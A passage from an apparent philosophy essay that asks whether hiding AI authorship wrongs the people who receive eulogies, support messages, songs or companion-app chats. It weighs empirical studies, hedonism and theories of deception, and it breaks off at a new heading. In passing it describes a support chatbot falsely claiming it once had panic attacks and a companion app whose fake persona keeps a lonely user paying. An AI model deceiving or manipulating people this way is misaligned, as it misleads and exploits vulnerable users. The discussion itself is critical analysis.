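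Rubin and colleagues also found that suspecting AI involvement can have some of the same effect as an AI label. The more people thought an AI had helped with a supposedly human reply, the less empathic they found it. Zhao did not find a significant effect, perhaps because the sample was smaller. If the finding holds, a recipient's experience can suffer even when the sender never admits to using AI.

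### Choosing a person and preferring the machine's reply

In these experiments the researchers decided who would answer, but Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, let participants choose and always told them the truth about the source. In their first study, 152 people imagined themselves in a series of painful situations. In one, they arrive at their parents' house, hoping to tell their father how much they care about him, and find that he has died in his sleep. For each situation, they picked from a deck of cards marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI" and read a reply from that source. Undergraduate research assistants had written the human replies, and GPT-4o had written the AI replies.

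Participants chose the human deck 57.1% of the time. In three more studies, with 196, 195 and 148 people, the figures were 57.8%, 62.1% and 58.4%. These preferences are real but not strong, and they varied a good deal between participants. In the first study, about 61% of participants mostly chose the human deck and 25% mostly chose the AI deck.

In all four studies, participants still rated the AI's replies more highly. The gap was 0.89 points on a seven-point scale in the first study and about 0.2 points in the third, where the human replies were a high-quality set that included some by trained crisis responders. In the fourth, a stranger or GPT-4o replied individually to participants' own troubles, and the gap was about a quarter of a point. Participants rated only the replies they had chosen, so the AI was rated only when someone was willing to hear from it, which may have raised its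 ratings a little.

Wenger and colleagues did not test concealment, since nobody in their studies had a false belief about the source. But they measured what people want before they read anything, which most experiments on labels do not. They also point out that their human responders were strangers, whose sympathy may be worth much less than a friend's. The mourner wanted words from one particular woman, and none of these experiments included anyone like her.

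### Stories, advice and music

The label effect also appears in creative writing, where readers aren't sharing their troubles and hoping to be heard. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Raj, Berg and Seamans, reports 16 preregistered experiments with 27,491 participants. People rated a piece of writing lower when they believed that an AI had written it or helped to write it. The average drop was 6.2%, according to the University of Michigan's Ross School of Business. Raj told PsyPost that the text stayed the same in every comparison, so the results don't measure how good AI writing is.

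Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, found a clear effect of AI labels in only one of two experiments. Participants read advice to a friend whose relationship might be about to end. Half the texts came from people and half from GPT-4, and the researchers picked the ones that earlier readers had thought most human. In the first experiment, with 641 participants, the label made no significant difference to any of four ratings. However, the average scores were all lower under the AI label, and almost a third of the original participants had failed to recall the instructions that contained the label. In the second experiment, with 500 participants, the researchers put the label and a small icon on every page, and the AI label lowered ratings of overall quality (d = 0.26) and emotional empathy (d = 0.21). In both experiments, readers thought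 the AI's advice was better than the human advice, whichever label it carried.

The first experiment also had a group who saw no label. They rated the quality of the AI's advice 4.08 out of 5, compared with 4.13 from readers who thought a person had written it and 3.91 from readers who thought an AI had. So readers who are told nothing about the source seem to respond much as they would to a human author, and most recipients of undisclosed AI work are in that position.

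These readers were onlookers, and the label may matter less to an onlooker than to the person addressed. Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, also asked outsiders to judge supportive replies. The outsiders rated the AI's replies above people's even when they knew which were which.

The results are more mixed for music, the closest match to the listener's case. Stammer, Strauss and Knees (2025), in *Perception of AI-Generated Music*, played AI-generated clips to 178 people and asked which emotions they felt, not which ones the music expressed. One group knew that an AI had composed the clips, while another believed they came from film soundtracks. The best predictor of how much people liked the clips, and of how strongly they felt, was their general attitude to AI. *Understanding Listener Perceptions of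 AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2025) reports that 152 listeners tended to find human music better at producing the intended mood, calm or upbeat, but leaned towards preferring the AI's clips. Both studies used instrumental pieces of about a minute, which are quite different from a song with words about a brother.

Unlabelled AI text often moves people as much as a stranger's writing does, or more. Learning that an AI wrote it usually weakens the response, but rarely removes most of it. In an experiment by Yin and colleagues, people who believed that Bing Chat had answered them still rated how heard they felt at 5.13 out of 7 on average. This is less surprising given that Anna Karenina moves readers who know she is fictional.

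### Prejudice, or a fact that mattered

Yin told USC that the experiment had basically found "a bias against AI". If so, people who lower their ratings are like Koestler's snobs, who value the same thing less because of the name attached to it.

Some of the evidence does suggest prejudice against AI. Participants rated replies as less accurate when they thought the replies came from Bing Chat, even though who wrote a reply has no bearing on whether it captures what you said, and you can check that for yourself. People with a warmer view of AI also penalised it less. That finding is harder to interpret, because they may be less prejudiced or may just care less whether anyone was listening.

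Alternatively, the label may give people relevant information about what they were responding to. If gratitude for care is appropriate only when someone cared, a person who becomes less grateful on learning that nobody did has corrected a mistake. In that case, the label should weaken responses that involve another mind more than responses that concern only the words.

In the experiment by Yin and colleagues, the AI label changed ratings of accuracy least and the sense of connection most. Rubin and colleagues found that the label effect came mainly from replies that shared the person's feelings or expressed care. Zhao's replication showed a similar pattern, with no significant effect on how well the reply seemed to understand the person. In the second experiment by Festor and colleagues, the label lowered emotional empathy but did not significantly change perceived understanding. However,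 it also had no significant effect on whether the author seemed motivated to help, which fits the pattern less well.

The wording of the questions matters here too. Festor and colleagues measured emotional empathy by asking whether the author "seems to experience similar emotions or situations". A reader who gives a lower score because they believe an AI wrote the advice is making a reasonable inference. The average under the AI label was still 3.08 out of 5, which is more surprising. People also seem unsure what such questions mean when they know the author is a machine. Participants in the studies by Wenger and colleagues thought the AI had put more effort into its replies than the human writers had, though a chatbot makes no effort in the ordinary sense.

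Prejudice and a relevant fact can both lower ratings. Authorship should not affect rated accuracy, so we could treat its drop of 0.32 as a rough measure of prejudice. Subtracting that leaves about half of the drop in feeling heard and about two-thirds of the drop in connection. The scales are not strictly comparable, so this is more of a guess than an estimate. An experiment could do better by adding a label saying that a person had pasted in a stock reply without reading the message. If ratings fell as far as they do for an AI, people would be reacting to the fact that nobody read the message, not to the machine.

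The evidence on stories is more ambiguous. Raj and his co-authors found that the drop in ratings was accompanied by a drop in how authentic the writing seemed. Readers who find a story less authentic may be thinking, correctly, that nobody lived through anything like it. Or they may just dislike the story and express that by calling it inauthentic.

Some psychologists think people value empathy partly because giving it takes time and attention, and a chatbot makes no such sacrifice. The Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* gives this explanation, but also quotes Mark Thornton, a psychologist at Dartmouth College, who thinks AI empathy is a synthesis of human empathy, drawn from countless people's attempts to comfort one another. If he is right, there was some human care behind the reply the help-seeker received, but it came from people who had never heard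 of her. She would be like someone comforted by a proverb they think a friend made up for them.

### Why a lower rating is not evidence of a wrong

To wrong someone is to breach a duty owed to them, and these experiments measure only how people respond. Someone can feel bad without having been wronged, or be wronged and feel fine. The owner of the bed in the napping case feels fine, but most philosophers who discuss the case think the napper wronged him. Raj and his co-authors leave open whether the label effect would fade as people got used to AI. Even if it did, people who had believed in a human author might still have a complaint.

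People can also feel worse without being wronged. In several of these studies, a true statement about who wrote the reply lowers the ratings. If a lower rating were a sign of a wrong, telling the help-seeker the truth would wrong her, and hiding it would do her a favour.

The researchers also misled people. Zhao told about half the participants that another participant was writing to them, when an AI wrote every reply. Most people would not think this a serious wrong, if it is one at all, because the participants had agreed to take part in a study. Festor and colleagues also had approval from an ethics board and debriefed everyone afterwards. The service that answered the help-seeker did not get her consent or ethics approval, and did not debrief her. Yet she might rate the reply exactly as a participant would, so the rating cannot explain why her case is worse.

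The experiments are more useful as evidence of what people care about. On Healey's account of the napper, whether an act wrongs you depends on which rules people could reasonably reject, given the interests they generally have. The choices that Wenger and colleagues recorded suggest that people commonly want to hear from a person, and that many do even when they expect the machine to do the job well. But people can want something without being owed it. Most diners would like the waiter to be fond of them, for example, but he doesn't owe them that. Some people also don't share the preference, and a student who would have picked the AI deck anyway has less to complain about than one who would have waited until morning for a volunteer.

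## The hedonist account: harm only through experience

The student who would have waited until morning for a volunteer did not get what she wanted, but she doesn't know that, and she feels better. Hedonists think this settles whether the concealment harmed her. Their argument has three steps:

1. Something can harm a person only if it affects her experience.
2. An AI origin that she never discovers leaves her experience just as it would have been.
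3. So an AI origin that she never discovers does not harm her.

Step 1 is the experience requirement, which hedonists have to accept.

Step 2 holds if the alternative was the same words from a volunteer, and a label would probably only have made the student feel a little worse. A volunteer might instead have rung her and talked for half an hour, which would have helped more. In that case, her loss comes from getting weaker help, which a label would not have made up for.

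The conclusion is only about harm. Hedonism is a theory of well-being, so a hedonist can still believe that people can wrong each other without harming them. An example in Bramble's *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being* (2016) leaves room for this. Tom, an old man stuck at home, has to listen to the Beatles because his wife insists on playing them. He thinks the music is worthless, but one day he finds himself enjoying "Please Please Me". Bramble thinks the pleasure is good for Tom in at least one respect, although his wife may still have been wrong to impose the music on him. A hedonist could likewise hold that the AI's eulogy did the mourner only good, but that his mother's friend wronged him by reading it as her own.

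That would be a harmless wrong, and a hedonist would need something other than hedonism to explain it. Many hedonists can't offer such an explanation because they are also utilitarians. To object to undisclosed AI origin, they have to find a bad effect.

### Counting the risk of discovery

The obvious bad effect is that secrets get out. We can see how much this matters by assigning it invented numbers, in arbitrary units of well-being.

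Let *b* be what the recipient gains by getting the AI's message instead of the worse one a person would have written. Let *L* be what she loses if she finds out, including the shock and any comfort that the message stops giving her. Let *p* be the probability that she finds out. Finally, let *t* be the cost to general trust, which falls on other people when they begin to doubt the kind letters they receive. The expected change in well-being is then

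*b* − *pL* − *t*

Suppose *b* is 4, *L* is 20 and *t* is 0. Hiding the AI's part then does more good than harm on average if *p*, the chance of discovery, is below 4/20, or 0.2. If *t* is 1, the threshold drops to (4 − 1)/20, or 0.15.

A hedonist can use this calculation to excuse the mourner's friend and condemn the support service. The friend wrote her prompt at home and told nobody. If the chance of discovery is 0.02 and no trust is lost, the expected change is 4 − 0.4, a gain of 3.6. The service is more likely to be found out because it has staff, a contract with a software company and records that somebody could leak. If the chance of discovery is 0.25 and the loss of trust counts for 1 per student, the expected change is 4 − 5 − 1, a loss of 2 for each student. A single leaked contract would also reveal the AI's role to a thousand students in the same week.

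The friend's excuse is weaker if many other people are doing the same. One eulogy with a hidden AI origin has almost no effect on trust. But if a hundred thousand of them a year made mourners suspicious of eulogies in general, at a total loss of 500,000 units, the average loss per eulogy would be 5 units, more than the 4 that each one gains. A loss of that size is plausible, given Rubin and colleagues' findings on the effect of mere suspicion. So a hedonist who evaluates general rules may condemn hiding a eulogy's AI origin, even where a hedonist who evaluates single acts would excuse it.

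The sum also leaves out the option of sending the AI's message and saying that an AI wrote it. Labels usually weaken people's response without removing most of it, so suppose the labelled message is worth 3 to the recipient instead of 4. She has nothing left to discover, so hiding the origin is better for her only if 4 − 20*p* is more than 3, so *p* must be below 0.05. On these figures, a hedonist would tell the truth in most cases.

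But the service could also improve its figures by hiding the AI better. Suppose a strict confidentiality clause for staff cuts *p* to 0.01 and prevents any public suspicion, so *t* is 0. Hiding is then worth 3.8 to each student, more than the label is worth. A hedonist who only adds up effects has to count the clause as an improvement, although most people would probably think it made the service's conduct worse.

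What the friend risked also differs from what happened. If the mourner dies without learning the truth, he gained 4 and lost nothing. A hedonist can blame the friend for risking the mourner's feelings, much as Edwards blames the napper for risking the owner's early return, but has to admit that the mourner ended up better off.

### Must a harm affect experience?

The three-step argument is only as strong as the case for the experience requirement. Bramble finds it intuitive that something with no effect on a person's experience does not "touch" that person in the way a harm must. For readers who don't share this intuition, Bramble argues that if things could harm or benefit us without affecting our experience, they could do so after we died. But nothing can harm or benefit us then. Van Gogh and Emily Dickinson, for example, dearly wanted people to appreciate their work and died believing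 that hardly anyone did. They are now immensely famous, but we still think of their lives as unfortunate.

This is a good argument against anyone who thinks that fame, or getting what you want, is a large part of well-being, but it is weaker against someone who thinks these things matter a little. Bramble concedes that Van Gogh's fame might have improved his life slightly and still left it a sad one, but sees no principled reason why such benefits should always be slight. Other philosophers reject the premise about death. Thomas Nagel, in *Death* (1970), holds that someone who breaks a deathbed promise injures the dead man.

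Even hedonists should distinguish what a person feels from what she notices. Bramble quotes the philosopher Daniel Haybron on a refrigerator that whines so constantly that its owner stops noticing it. When it falls silent, he realises it had been spoiling his mood and giving him a headache. So a hedonist can allow that a secret might make someone's evenings a little worse without her knowing that anything was wrong. Step 2 requires her experience to be the same, which is a stronger condition than her having no complaints.

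### The experience machine

The most famous objection to the experience requirement is Robert Nozick's *The Experience Machine* (1974). Nozick imagines that neuropsychologists can give you any experience you like by stimulating your brain. You might think you were writing a great novel or making a friend while you were actually floating in a tank with electrodes attached to your head. He expected people to refuse to spend their lives there, and inferred that something matters to us besides how our lives feel from the inside.

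Most people say they would refuse to enter the experience machine. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, 84% of participants refused in a 2014 study by Dan Weijers, and 71% refused in a 2018 study by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven, who used a shorter version of the story. For decades, philosophers commonly took this reaction to refute hedonism, but there are three main reasons to doubt that it does.

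Some people reject part of the story, for example by worrying that the machine will break down even though the story rules this out. Philosophers call this imaginative resistance, and Weijers found it in 34% of those who refused. If we leave these people out, about 78% of the remaining participants refused, so imaginative resistance explains only a little of the result.

People may also prefer whatever they already have, a tendency called status quo bias. Felipe De Brigard told participants that they had been living in a machine and asked whether they wanted to leave. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that only 13% chose reality. But *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement* (Hawkins 2016) says that De Brigard used several versions, and that answers were divided and depended on how good the real life sounded. The 13% figure therefore doesn't represent the whole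 study. Weijers tried to reduce the bias by asking people to choose for a stranger who had already spent half her life in a machine. A small majority, 55%, chose pleasure over reality for her.

When Hindriks and Douven replaced the machine with a pill, the share of people choosing pleasure rose from 29% to 53%. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this is a different choice, because people who take the pill still perceive the real world but have feelings that don't suit their circumstances. For the four recipients, though, the pill may be the better comparison. The listener is sitting in a real car and hearing a real song, and at most some of her feelings don't fit. If only about half of people mind that, comparing her to someone in the machine overstates her loss. However, the people in the study were deciding for themselves whether to take the pill, and nobody gave the listener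 a choice.

### What refusing the machine proves

Jason Kawall (1999) argues in *The Experience Machine and Mental State Theories of Wellbeing* that hedonists could be right even if everyone understood the story perfectly and refused the machine, because people value many things besides their own well-being. A stamp collector loves his stamps and not just the pleasure they give him, but they may improve his life only through that pleasure and their other effects on his mind. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades cares about them more than about his own good, and someone who refuses the machine might be making a similar sacrifice. Kawall adds that most people would also turn down a happier and more productive life in the real world if they could never see their family again, so the refusals may have little to do with machines.

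Hawkins makes a similar point about knowledge. She would not enter the machine, because she would never learn what became of the people she loves. She tends to think that such knowledge is good for her, but she is fairly sure she would want it even if it weren't. We can't tell which refusals come from people's view of their own good unless we already have a theory of well-being. Hawkins doesn't think De Brigard's results help hedonists, because critics of hedonism need to show only that life in the machine isn't the best life. They can agree that it is better than a miserable life outside.

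She prefers a version based on an idea from the philosopher Roger Crisp, in which nobody has to choose anything. Molly lives a wonderful life and dies at a hundred. Scientists attach her twin sister, Polly, to a machine at birth, and Polly has exactly the same experiences as Molly for a hundred years. A hedonist has to say that Molly's life was no better than Polly's.

If you think Molly's life was better than Polly's, Hawkins asks you to say why. The reason might be the facts, since Polly wanted to visit Japan and never did, or it might be what Polly knew, since nearly everything she believed about her life was false. The answer matters for the listener too, because a label on the song would tell her that AI made it but would not give her a songwriter who had lost a brother. If only knowledge matters, the concealment harmed her and an honest label would have prevented the harm. If only the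 facts matter, the label could at most have sent her to look for another song.

The comparison of the twins has its own flaw, which Weijers calls the freebie problem. Molly's life has everything that Polly's has plus contact with reality, so anyone even slightly unsure that hedonism is true should prefer it. In a study by Richard Rowland, more than 90% of participants preferred the real life in a comparison like this, but he did not let them answer that the two lives were equally good. In *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being* (2018), Chad Stevenson makes a related complaint about the older surveys, which offered only the machine or reality, with no "I don't know" option. He thinks that respondents weigh trade-offs and that their answers don't directly reveal what they think is good for them.

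### The deceived businessman

Shelly Kagan's example of the deceived businessman involves no machine and is closer to the cases of the mourner and the chat user. A man dies happy, believing that his family loved him and his colleagues respected him. In fact, his wife was unfaithful, and his children and colleagues were using him. Another man had exactly the same experiences, but his family and colleagues were sincere. Most people think the second man had the better life.

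Bramble doubts that we can really imagine an unloving wife giving her husband the same experiences as a loving one, because nobody could fake love that well for years. She would be too impatient on some days and too patient on others, and she would miss chances to comfort him or make him laugh. He might never suspect anything, but he would miss some of the pleasures of love without noticing, as a man may have a headache from a noise he has stopped hearing. Bramble writes that "the pleasures of love require love." Bramble also argues that Nozick's experience machine may be unable to give you what a friend can, because nobody in it or behind it loves you.

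AI makes this defence harder to rely on, because the defence depends on imitations being poor. In the experiment by Yin and colleagues, people felt more heard by a chatbot's reply than by another participant's when both were labelled as human. That was only one reply from a stranger, though, and Bramble has in mind a lifetime of love. The studio in China hired real people mainly for video calls, so its owners may have agreed with Bramble that faces are hard to fake. But Bramble accepts that if a machine could work out how to behave, it would be best for a person to plug in, and argues that our doubts about this count for little while we can't picture how a machine would do it. That is easier to picture now than it was in 2016. If the chat user's imaginary girlfriend gave him everything he would feel with a real one, Bramble would have to say that he had lost nothing.

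Weijers (2017), in *Has the deceived businessman been deceiving philosophers?*, thinks the original example is unfair as well as implausible. Besides the freebie problem, the deceivers are selfish, and we may look down on the businessman for not noticing the deception. Weijers offers a gentler story about a married couple, Jenny and Fred, who love to talk about why they are atheists. Fred secretly becomes religious. He keeps up the conversations because Jenny enjoys them, and his new faith makes him a more attentive husband. They die together in a balloon accident, and she never finds out. In another version of her life, Fred takes up an online game instead, doesn't deceive her about anything important, and the marriage is a little less happy. Weijers asks which version of her life is better.

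It's not obvious that the undeceived Jenny did. Her story closely matches the mourner's, because his friend also meant well and made him feel better. But we can learn little from it about the chat user, because Fred loved Jenny, whatever he believed about God, and she was right to think so.

### Why finding out hurts

Nagel objects that hedonists can't explain why discovering a betrayal hurts so much. He starts from the saying that what you don't know can't hurt you. If that were true, it would be no misfortune for a man that his friends betray him and mock him behind his back, provided he never suffers as a result. Hedonists say that betrayal is bad because people suffer when they learn of it. In a later version of the essay, quoted in Fischer's *Our Stories* (2009), Nagel replies that the natural view is the reverse, that finding out makes us unhappy because it is bad to be betrayed.

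Nagel himself thinks that most good and bad fortune depends on a person's history and possibilities, whatever that person feels at the moment. He gives the example of a man who cheerfully wastes his life trying to communicate with asparagus plants.

Kawall's example of a stamp collector suggests a reply. If a rare stamp burns while the collector is asleep, he is reasonably upset in the morning because he cared about it, but his life need not have been going worse during the night. Likewise, the mourner's distress on learning about the eulogy could be reasonable if he has lost or been denied something he cares about, even if his well-being was unaffected until he found out. Kawall also suspects that when we judge an undiscovered deception to be bad for someone, we are implicitly imagining how it would feel to discover it.

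I think the first reply is better than the second.

The stamp collector's distress makes sense only because he had reason to care about the stamp. Given Nagel's argument, hedonists therefore still have to explain what the mourner had reason to care about. Perhaps his friend owed him her own words, or at least the truth about whose they were. That would explain why he is more hurt than he would be to learn that the caterer had used frozen pastry. This answer is compatible with hedonism because it doesn't require him to have been worse off before he found out, but it relies on a wrong that hedonism doesn't explain.

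A stricter hedonist could say that people have learned to dread betrayal because it usually turns out badly. This may be true, but it makes the mourner's distress look like a reflex that he should try to get over if his friend's secret did him no other harm.

### Feeling loved and being loved

Richard Kraut (2017), in *Oysters and Experience Machines*, rejects hedonism but keeps the idea that well-being consists entirely of experience. He thinks pleasure is only one of the experiences that are good for us, along with intellectual exploration, a sense of accomplishment, and feelings of loving and being loved. He imagines a man in Nozick's experience machine who seems to hear a violinist playing Bach's unaccompanied sonatas in a small hall. Kraut thinks the man is no worse off for being wrong about where the music comes from.

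This is plausible for Bach and for the listener's pleasure in her melody, but harder to accept for feelings of being loved. Kraut set aside the problem of false friends in that lecture. L. Nandi Theunissen (2023), in *Activity, Consciousness and Well-Being*, points out that Kraut's later book commits him to the view that whether your friends actually care for you makes no difference to the quality of your life, so long as your experience is the same.

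Theunissen replies that we often aim at something beyond our own experience. A novelist wants to write a book that readers will appreciate. If they do and she never hears of it, she misses the pleasure of knowing, but she has still succeeded. Theunissen calls pleasure "the flower but not the fruit" and says the same of being in a relationship with someone. On this view, the chat user has failed at something that mattered to him, because the woman he set out to get to know did not exist.

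Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Quality of Life*, a review of Kraut's book, makes much the same distinction. The reviewer agrees that tasting food, playing chess and listening to music could be as good, or almost as good, in a machine, but can't accept this about loving imaginary people and seeming to be loved by them. He admits he has no argument that would persuade someone who disagrees, and suspects that they have reached "philosophical bedrock".

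The philosopher L. W. Sumner's view, as Hawkins describes it, falls between Kraut's and his critics'. Sumner thinks that nobody's life goes well without happiness, but that happiness counts for less when it depends on false information. So a person can be worse off than she thinks, but never better off. This view gives sensible results for the four recipients. The chat user's happiness depends almost entirely on a falsehood, so his life is going much worse than he believes. The help-seeker's relief depends little on a falsehood if what calmed her was the fact that panic attacks pass. The mourner is somewhere in between, because his mother's friend really did care about her.

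For readers who find this convincing, Kraut suggests that even if some goods lie outside experience, enough good experience might be worth more than any amount of them. That would make the listener's loss trivial. It is less reassuring for the chat user, who would not have had the experience he values most if he had known the truth.

### The good that hidden AI does

Hedonists are right that the help-seeker gained something. She was frightened and then she was calm, and it would be odd to call her calm an illusion because she was wrong about who had written to her. Most critics of hedonism can agree. Hawkins notes that many of them count happiness as a real good, which is why they can recommend the experience machine to someone whose life is wretched enough. If no volunteer was awake, and a label would have made her distrust the reply, then honesty would have deprived her of some of that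 calm.

But suppose there are two such services. At one, the manager knows that an AI answers the messages and hides it from the students. At the other, a software fault sends the messages to an AI, and everyone there, including the manager, believes volunteers are replying. The students get the same replies and the same comfort, and nobody ever finds out. A hedonist has to say that the students at both services are equally well off, which may be true, but only the first manager has lied to them.

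## The deception account: a false belief about the source

If you think that the manager who hid the AI wronged the students, and that the one with the software fault did not, you are probably relying on an argument like this:

1. The presenter, meaning whoever offers the song or message, causes or sustains the recipient's belief that a human being made it.
2. The presenter knows, or should know, that this matters to the recipient.
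3. The recipient is entitled to rely on the belief.
4. By using the false belief to win the recipient's attention or feeling, the presenter takes a choice out of the recipient's hands.
5. So the presenter wrongs the recipient, whether or not the recipient's life goes any worse.

The argument doesn't depend on how the recipient feels or whether she finds out. The strict confidentiality clause counted in the service's favor on a hedonist calculation, but here it counts against the manager because its purpose is to maintain a false belief.

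### What it takes to deceive someone

To deceive someone is to knowingly cause or sustain a false belief in them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* starts from a dictionary definition, "To cause to believe what is false", which is too broad. Under that definition, a white wall deceives you if it looks red at sunset and you believe it is red. Steffi also deceives Paul if she tells him about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and he expects a talk on C. S. Lewis. Many philosophers would say she misled him without deceiving him, because deception must be intentional. Others think people can deceive by accident.

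A definition that requires the deceiver to act knowingly falls between these views. On that definition, Steffi doesn't deceive Paul, because she has no idea what he thinks. But the mourner's friend does deceive the mourner, even if she never wanted credit for the eulogy, provided she realises he will think she wrote it.

People can also deceive by saying something true, which philosophers call paltering. For example, an academic might book a hotel room as "Dr", hoping the staff will take her for a wealthy physician. Fenix Flexin's statement about the recording of "RUBBERZ" may be another example, if it was literally true.

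Some definitions add that the deceiver must produce the evidence the victim relies on. Andrew deceives Ben if he writes a book that pretends to prove there are vampires in England and Ben believes it, but not if he only gets Ben to read somebody else's book. On this definition, the person who wrote the invented band's biography deceived the listener, but a streaming company that knew the band was invented and displayed the biography anyway might not have. That seems too lenient, because the company could have corrected her with one line.

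### When silence deceives

The mourner's friend made no claim about who wrote the eulogy, but silence can sometimes deceive. In a footnote to *Sex, Lies, and Consent*, Dougherty (2013) points out that he hasn't told his readers the colour of his eyes, but he isn't deceiving them about it. Someone who keeps quiet about a sexually transmitted disease, however, may well be deceiving a partner. If everyone knows that people are supposed to mention such a disease, saying nothing communicates that there is nothing to mention. Fallis, in *Lying and omissions*, thinks that silence can even be a lie in a setting where people can take it as a statement.

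The people at the funeral would probably have expected the friend to say where the words came from. Someone who reads a poem at a funeral usually names the poet, and if she doesn't, people assume she wrote it.

The help-seeker's case is less clear. A student in 2026 has probably met many chatbots on help pages, so if the service doesn't say who is answering, she may not assume it is a person. But if the service shows photographs of its volunteers on its home page, or signs the AI's replies with a first name, she has good reason to think that a person wrote back.

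The listener may never have asked herself who made the song, and without the biography she might have had no definite belief for anyone to sustain. The Stanford Encyclopedia also describes negative deception, in which someone keeps you from gaining a true belief, for example by hiding part of the newspaper so you won't read about a distant earthquake. Anyone who removed an AI label from the song before uploading it would be deceiving her in this way. But she would probably have been astonished to learn that nobody had sung it, which suggests she did believe someone had, though she had never put that belief into words.

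It is harder to say what right a silent presenter violates. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan held that if someone asserts something to you, you have a right to expect that they believe it. The friend seems to respect that right if she believes what she read out, such as that the mourner's mother was the kindest woman she had ever known. The mourner is mistaken about where the words came from, but she asserted nothing about that. So premise 3, that the recipient is entitled to rely on the belief, needs more support in her case than it would if she had lied.

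### Who deceives when the AI has no intentions

The friend, the manager, the band's inventor and the dating app's owners all knew that an AI had produced the words, so we don't need to decide whether the AI intended anything. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) makes a similar point about manipulation. Most people think that AI systems lack intentions, but we can still ask what their designers and deployers wanted.

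The philosopher John Danaher writes in *Robot Betrayal* that a robot deceives when it uses a signal, such as speech or a facial expression, in a way that breaks the norms for that signal and serves an ulterior end of the robot's or of a third party. He recommends asking whose motives the signals really serve, which he calls the Cyrano de Bergerac question. In the play, Cyrano writes love letters to Roxane for the better-looking Christian to send. Cyrano meant what he wrote, so Roxane was at least in love with somebody. If the chat user asked the same question about the messages he received, he would find a company that wanted him to keep using its app.

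Sometimes nobody intends the falsehood. In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney (2024) imagines a political campaign that sends individual messages written by a language model, some with false statements that nobody on the staff knows about. Similarly, a support chatbot might tell a student that it used to have panic attacks too, even though nobody asked it to say this.

Judith Simon, who teaches the ethics of information technology at the University of Hamburg, would call this deception. In *Generative AI and Four Types of Deception*, published on the American Philosophical Association's blog, she gives three reasons for not requiring intent. Unintended deception can do the same damage, outsiders often can't tell whether anyone intended it, and requiring intent makes it harder to hold developers responsible. Simon draws a comparison with discrimination, where people disagree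 about whether an employer must mean to discriminate or whether a practice only has to put one group at a disadvantage. Intent is hard to prove in court, so the second standard makes it easier for workers to sue.

This is a good reason to hold companies responsible for things they should have checked. But it also makes the manager with the software fault a deceiver, which hides the difference we began with. It is clearer to say that this manager misled the students and then ask whether that was careless. A service for distressed students probably ought to know who is answering them. If it never checked, it may have wronged them by neglect, which is different from lying.

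Users can also help deceive themselves. Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig (2026), in *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI*, take up Simone Natale's idea of banal deception, which is built into defaults and ordinary conversation and depends on the user's involvement. The chat user may have noticed that the woman replied within seconds at four in the morning, and decided not to think about it. By Dougherty's reasoning, this would not excuse the app's owners. Some victims of a Ponzi scheme believe the swindler partly because they want to, but he treats them no better than the other victims.

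### What the false belief is about

Danaher sorts robot deceptions by what they are about. In external state deception, a robot misleads you about the world, as a medical robot might by exaggerating your illness to sell you treatment. In superficial state deception, it seems to have a feeling or an ability that it lacks. In hidden state deception, it conceals an ability that it has, for example by looking away from you while a concealed camera keeps recording.

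Sahebi and Montefiore apply these categories to people who pass off an AI's work as their own. In their milder example, you use ChatGPT to tidy your meeting notes, and a colleague remarks on how clear they are. Your colleague may be right that you can write clear notes, but is wrong to think you did so this time. Sahebi and Montefiore count this as external state deception because it concerns what happened. They find it objectionable but permissible, since people let trivial misunderstandings like this pass all the time.

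They analyse the eulogy in much the same way. The friend may truly have wished the mourner's mother well. If so, the mourner is right about the friend's feelings, but he is still wrong to think that the eulogy demonstrates them. This seems the right account of his mistake, and it explains why only some of his gratitude is fitting.

The notes and the eulogy both involve external state deception, so the category can't explain why the eulogy is worse. Sahebi and Montefiore say it is worse because it matters to the mourner that his mother's friend is the source. They add that what counts as trivial depends on the setting. Hardly anyone objects to a spell-checker, but a contestant who used one in a spelling bee would be cheating. They also say that failing to disclose AI use is wrong if people deserve the information, but premise 3 still has to establish that people do deserve it.

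The chat user's case seems to be one of superficial state deception, since the chatbot seemed to love him. Danaher, however, thinks that most of what critics call superficial state deception isn't deception at all. We can't look into anyone's mind, so we have to judge each other's feelings by behaviour, and he thinks we should judge robots the same way. On this view, which he calls ethical behaviourism, you are entitled to treat a robot's affection as real if its affectionate behaviour is full and consistent. Painted eyes shouldn't convince you that a robot can see, but if it follows you around the room and describes your clothes, you have good evidence that it can.

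Even if Danaher is right, the app's owners deceived the chat user by giving the woman a face and a life story when no such woman existed. Danaher also says that a robot may be a false friend if it shows affection at some times and acts against your interests at others, which could describe an app designed to keep a lonely man paying. A more general weakness of his view is that ethical behaviourism concerns what we have good reason to believe, and people can have excellent reasons for a false belief. A better imitation would give the chat user better reasons to believe he was loved, but he would still be mistaken if nobody loved him.

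Danaher is much harder on hidden state deception, which he regards as a form of betrayal within a close relationship. He borrows the philosopher Avishai Margalit's distinction between thin relations, such as a purchase, and thick ones, such as friendship, which involve duties of loyalty. Danaher argues that companies that market a robot as a companion can't escape those duties by saying it is only a robot. He notes that some professional relationships, such as a lawyer's with a client, also involve special loyalty. Most of them cover a narrow range of work, but the idea would extend easily to a service that invites frightened students to confide in it.

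Simon lists four things people can be wrong about: whether they are talking to a human being; what an AI is capable of; AI-generated content, such as a deepfake; and what a tool does, as when they take a chatbot for a search engine that retrieves existing texts. Simon notes that one mistake can lead to another. Because the help-seeker thinks a person is answering, she also credits the sender with understanding. If she found out that an AI was answering, she might lose trust in the service, or in messages from strangers generally.

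Simon's types don't fit the mourner very well. The mourner knows who is talking to him, has no views about AI, and may have heard nothing false about his mother. Sahebi and Montefiore's version fits him better because it starts with the person who uses the AI.

### Should the standard be stricter for AI?

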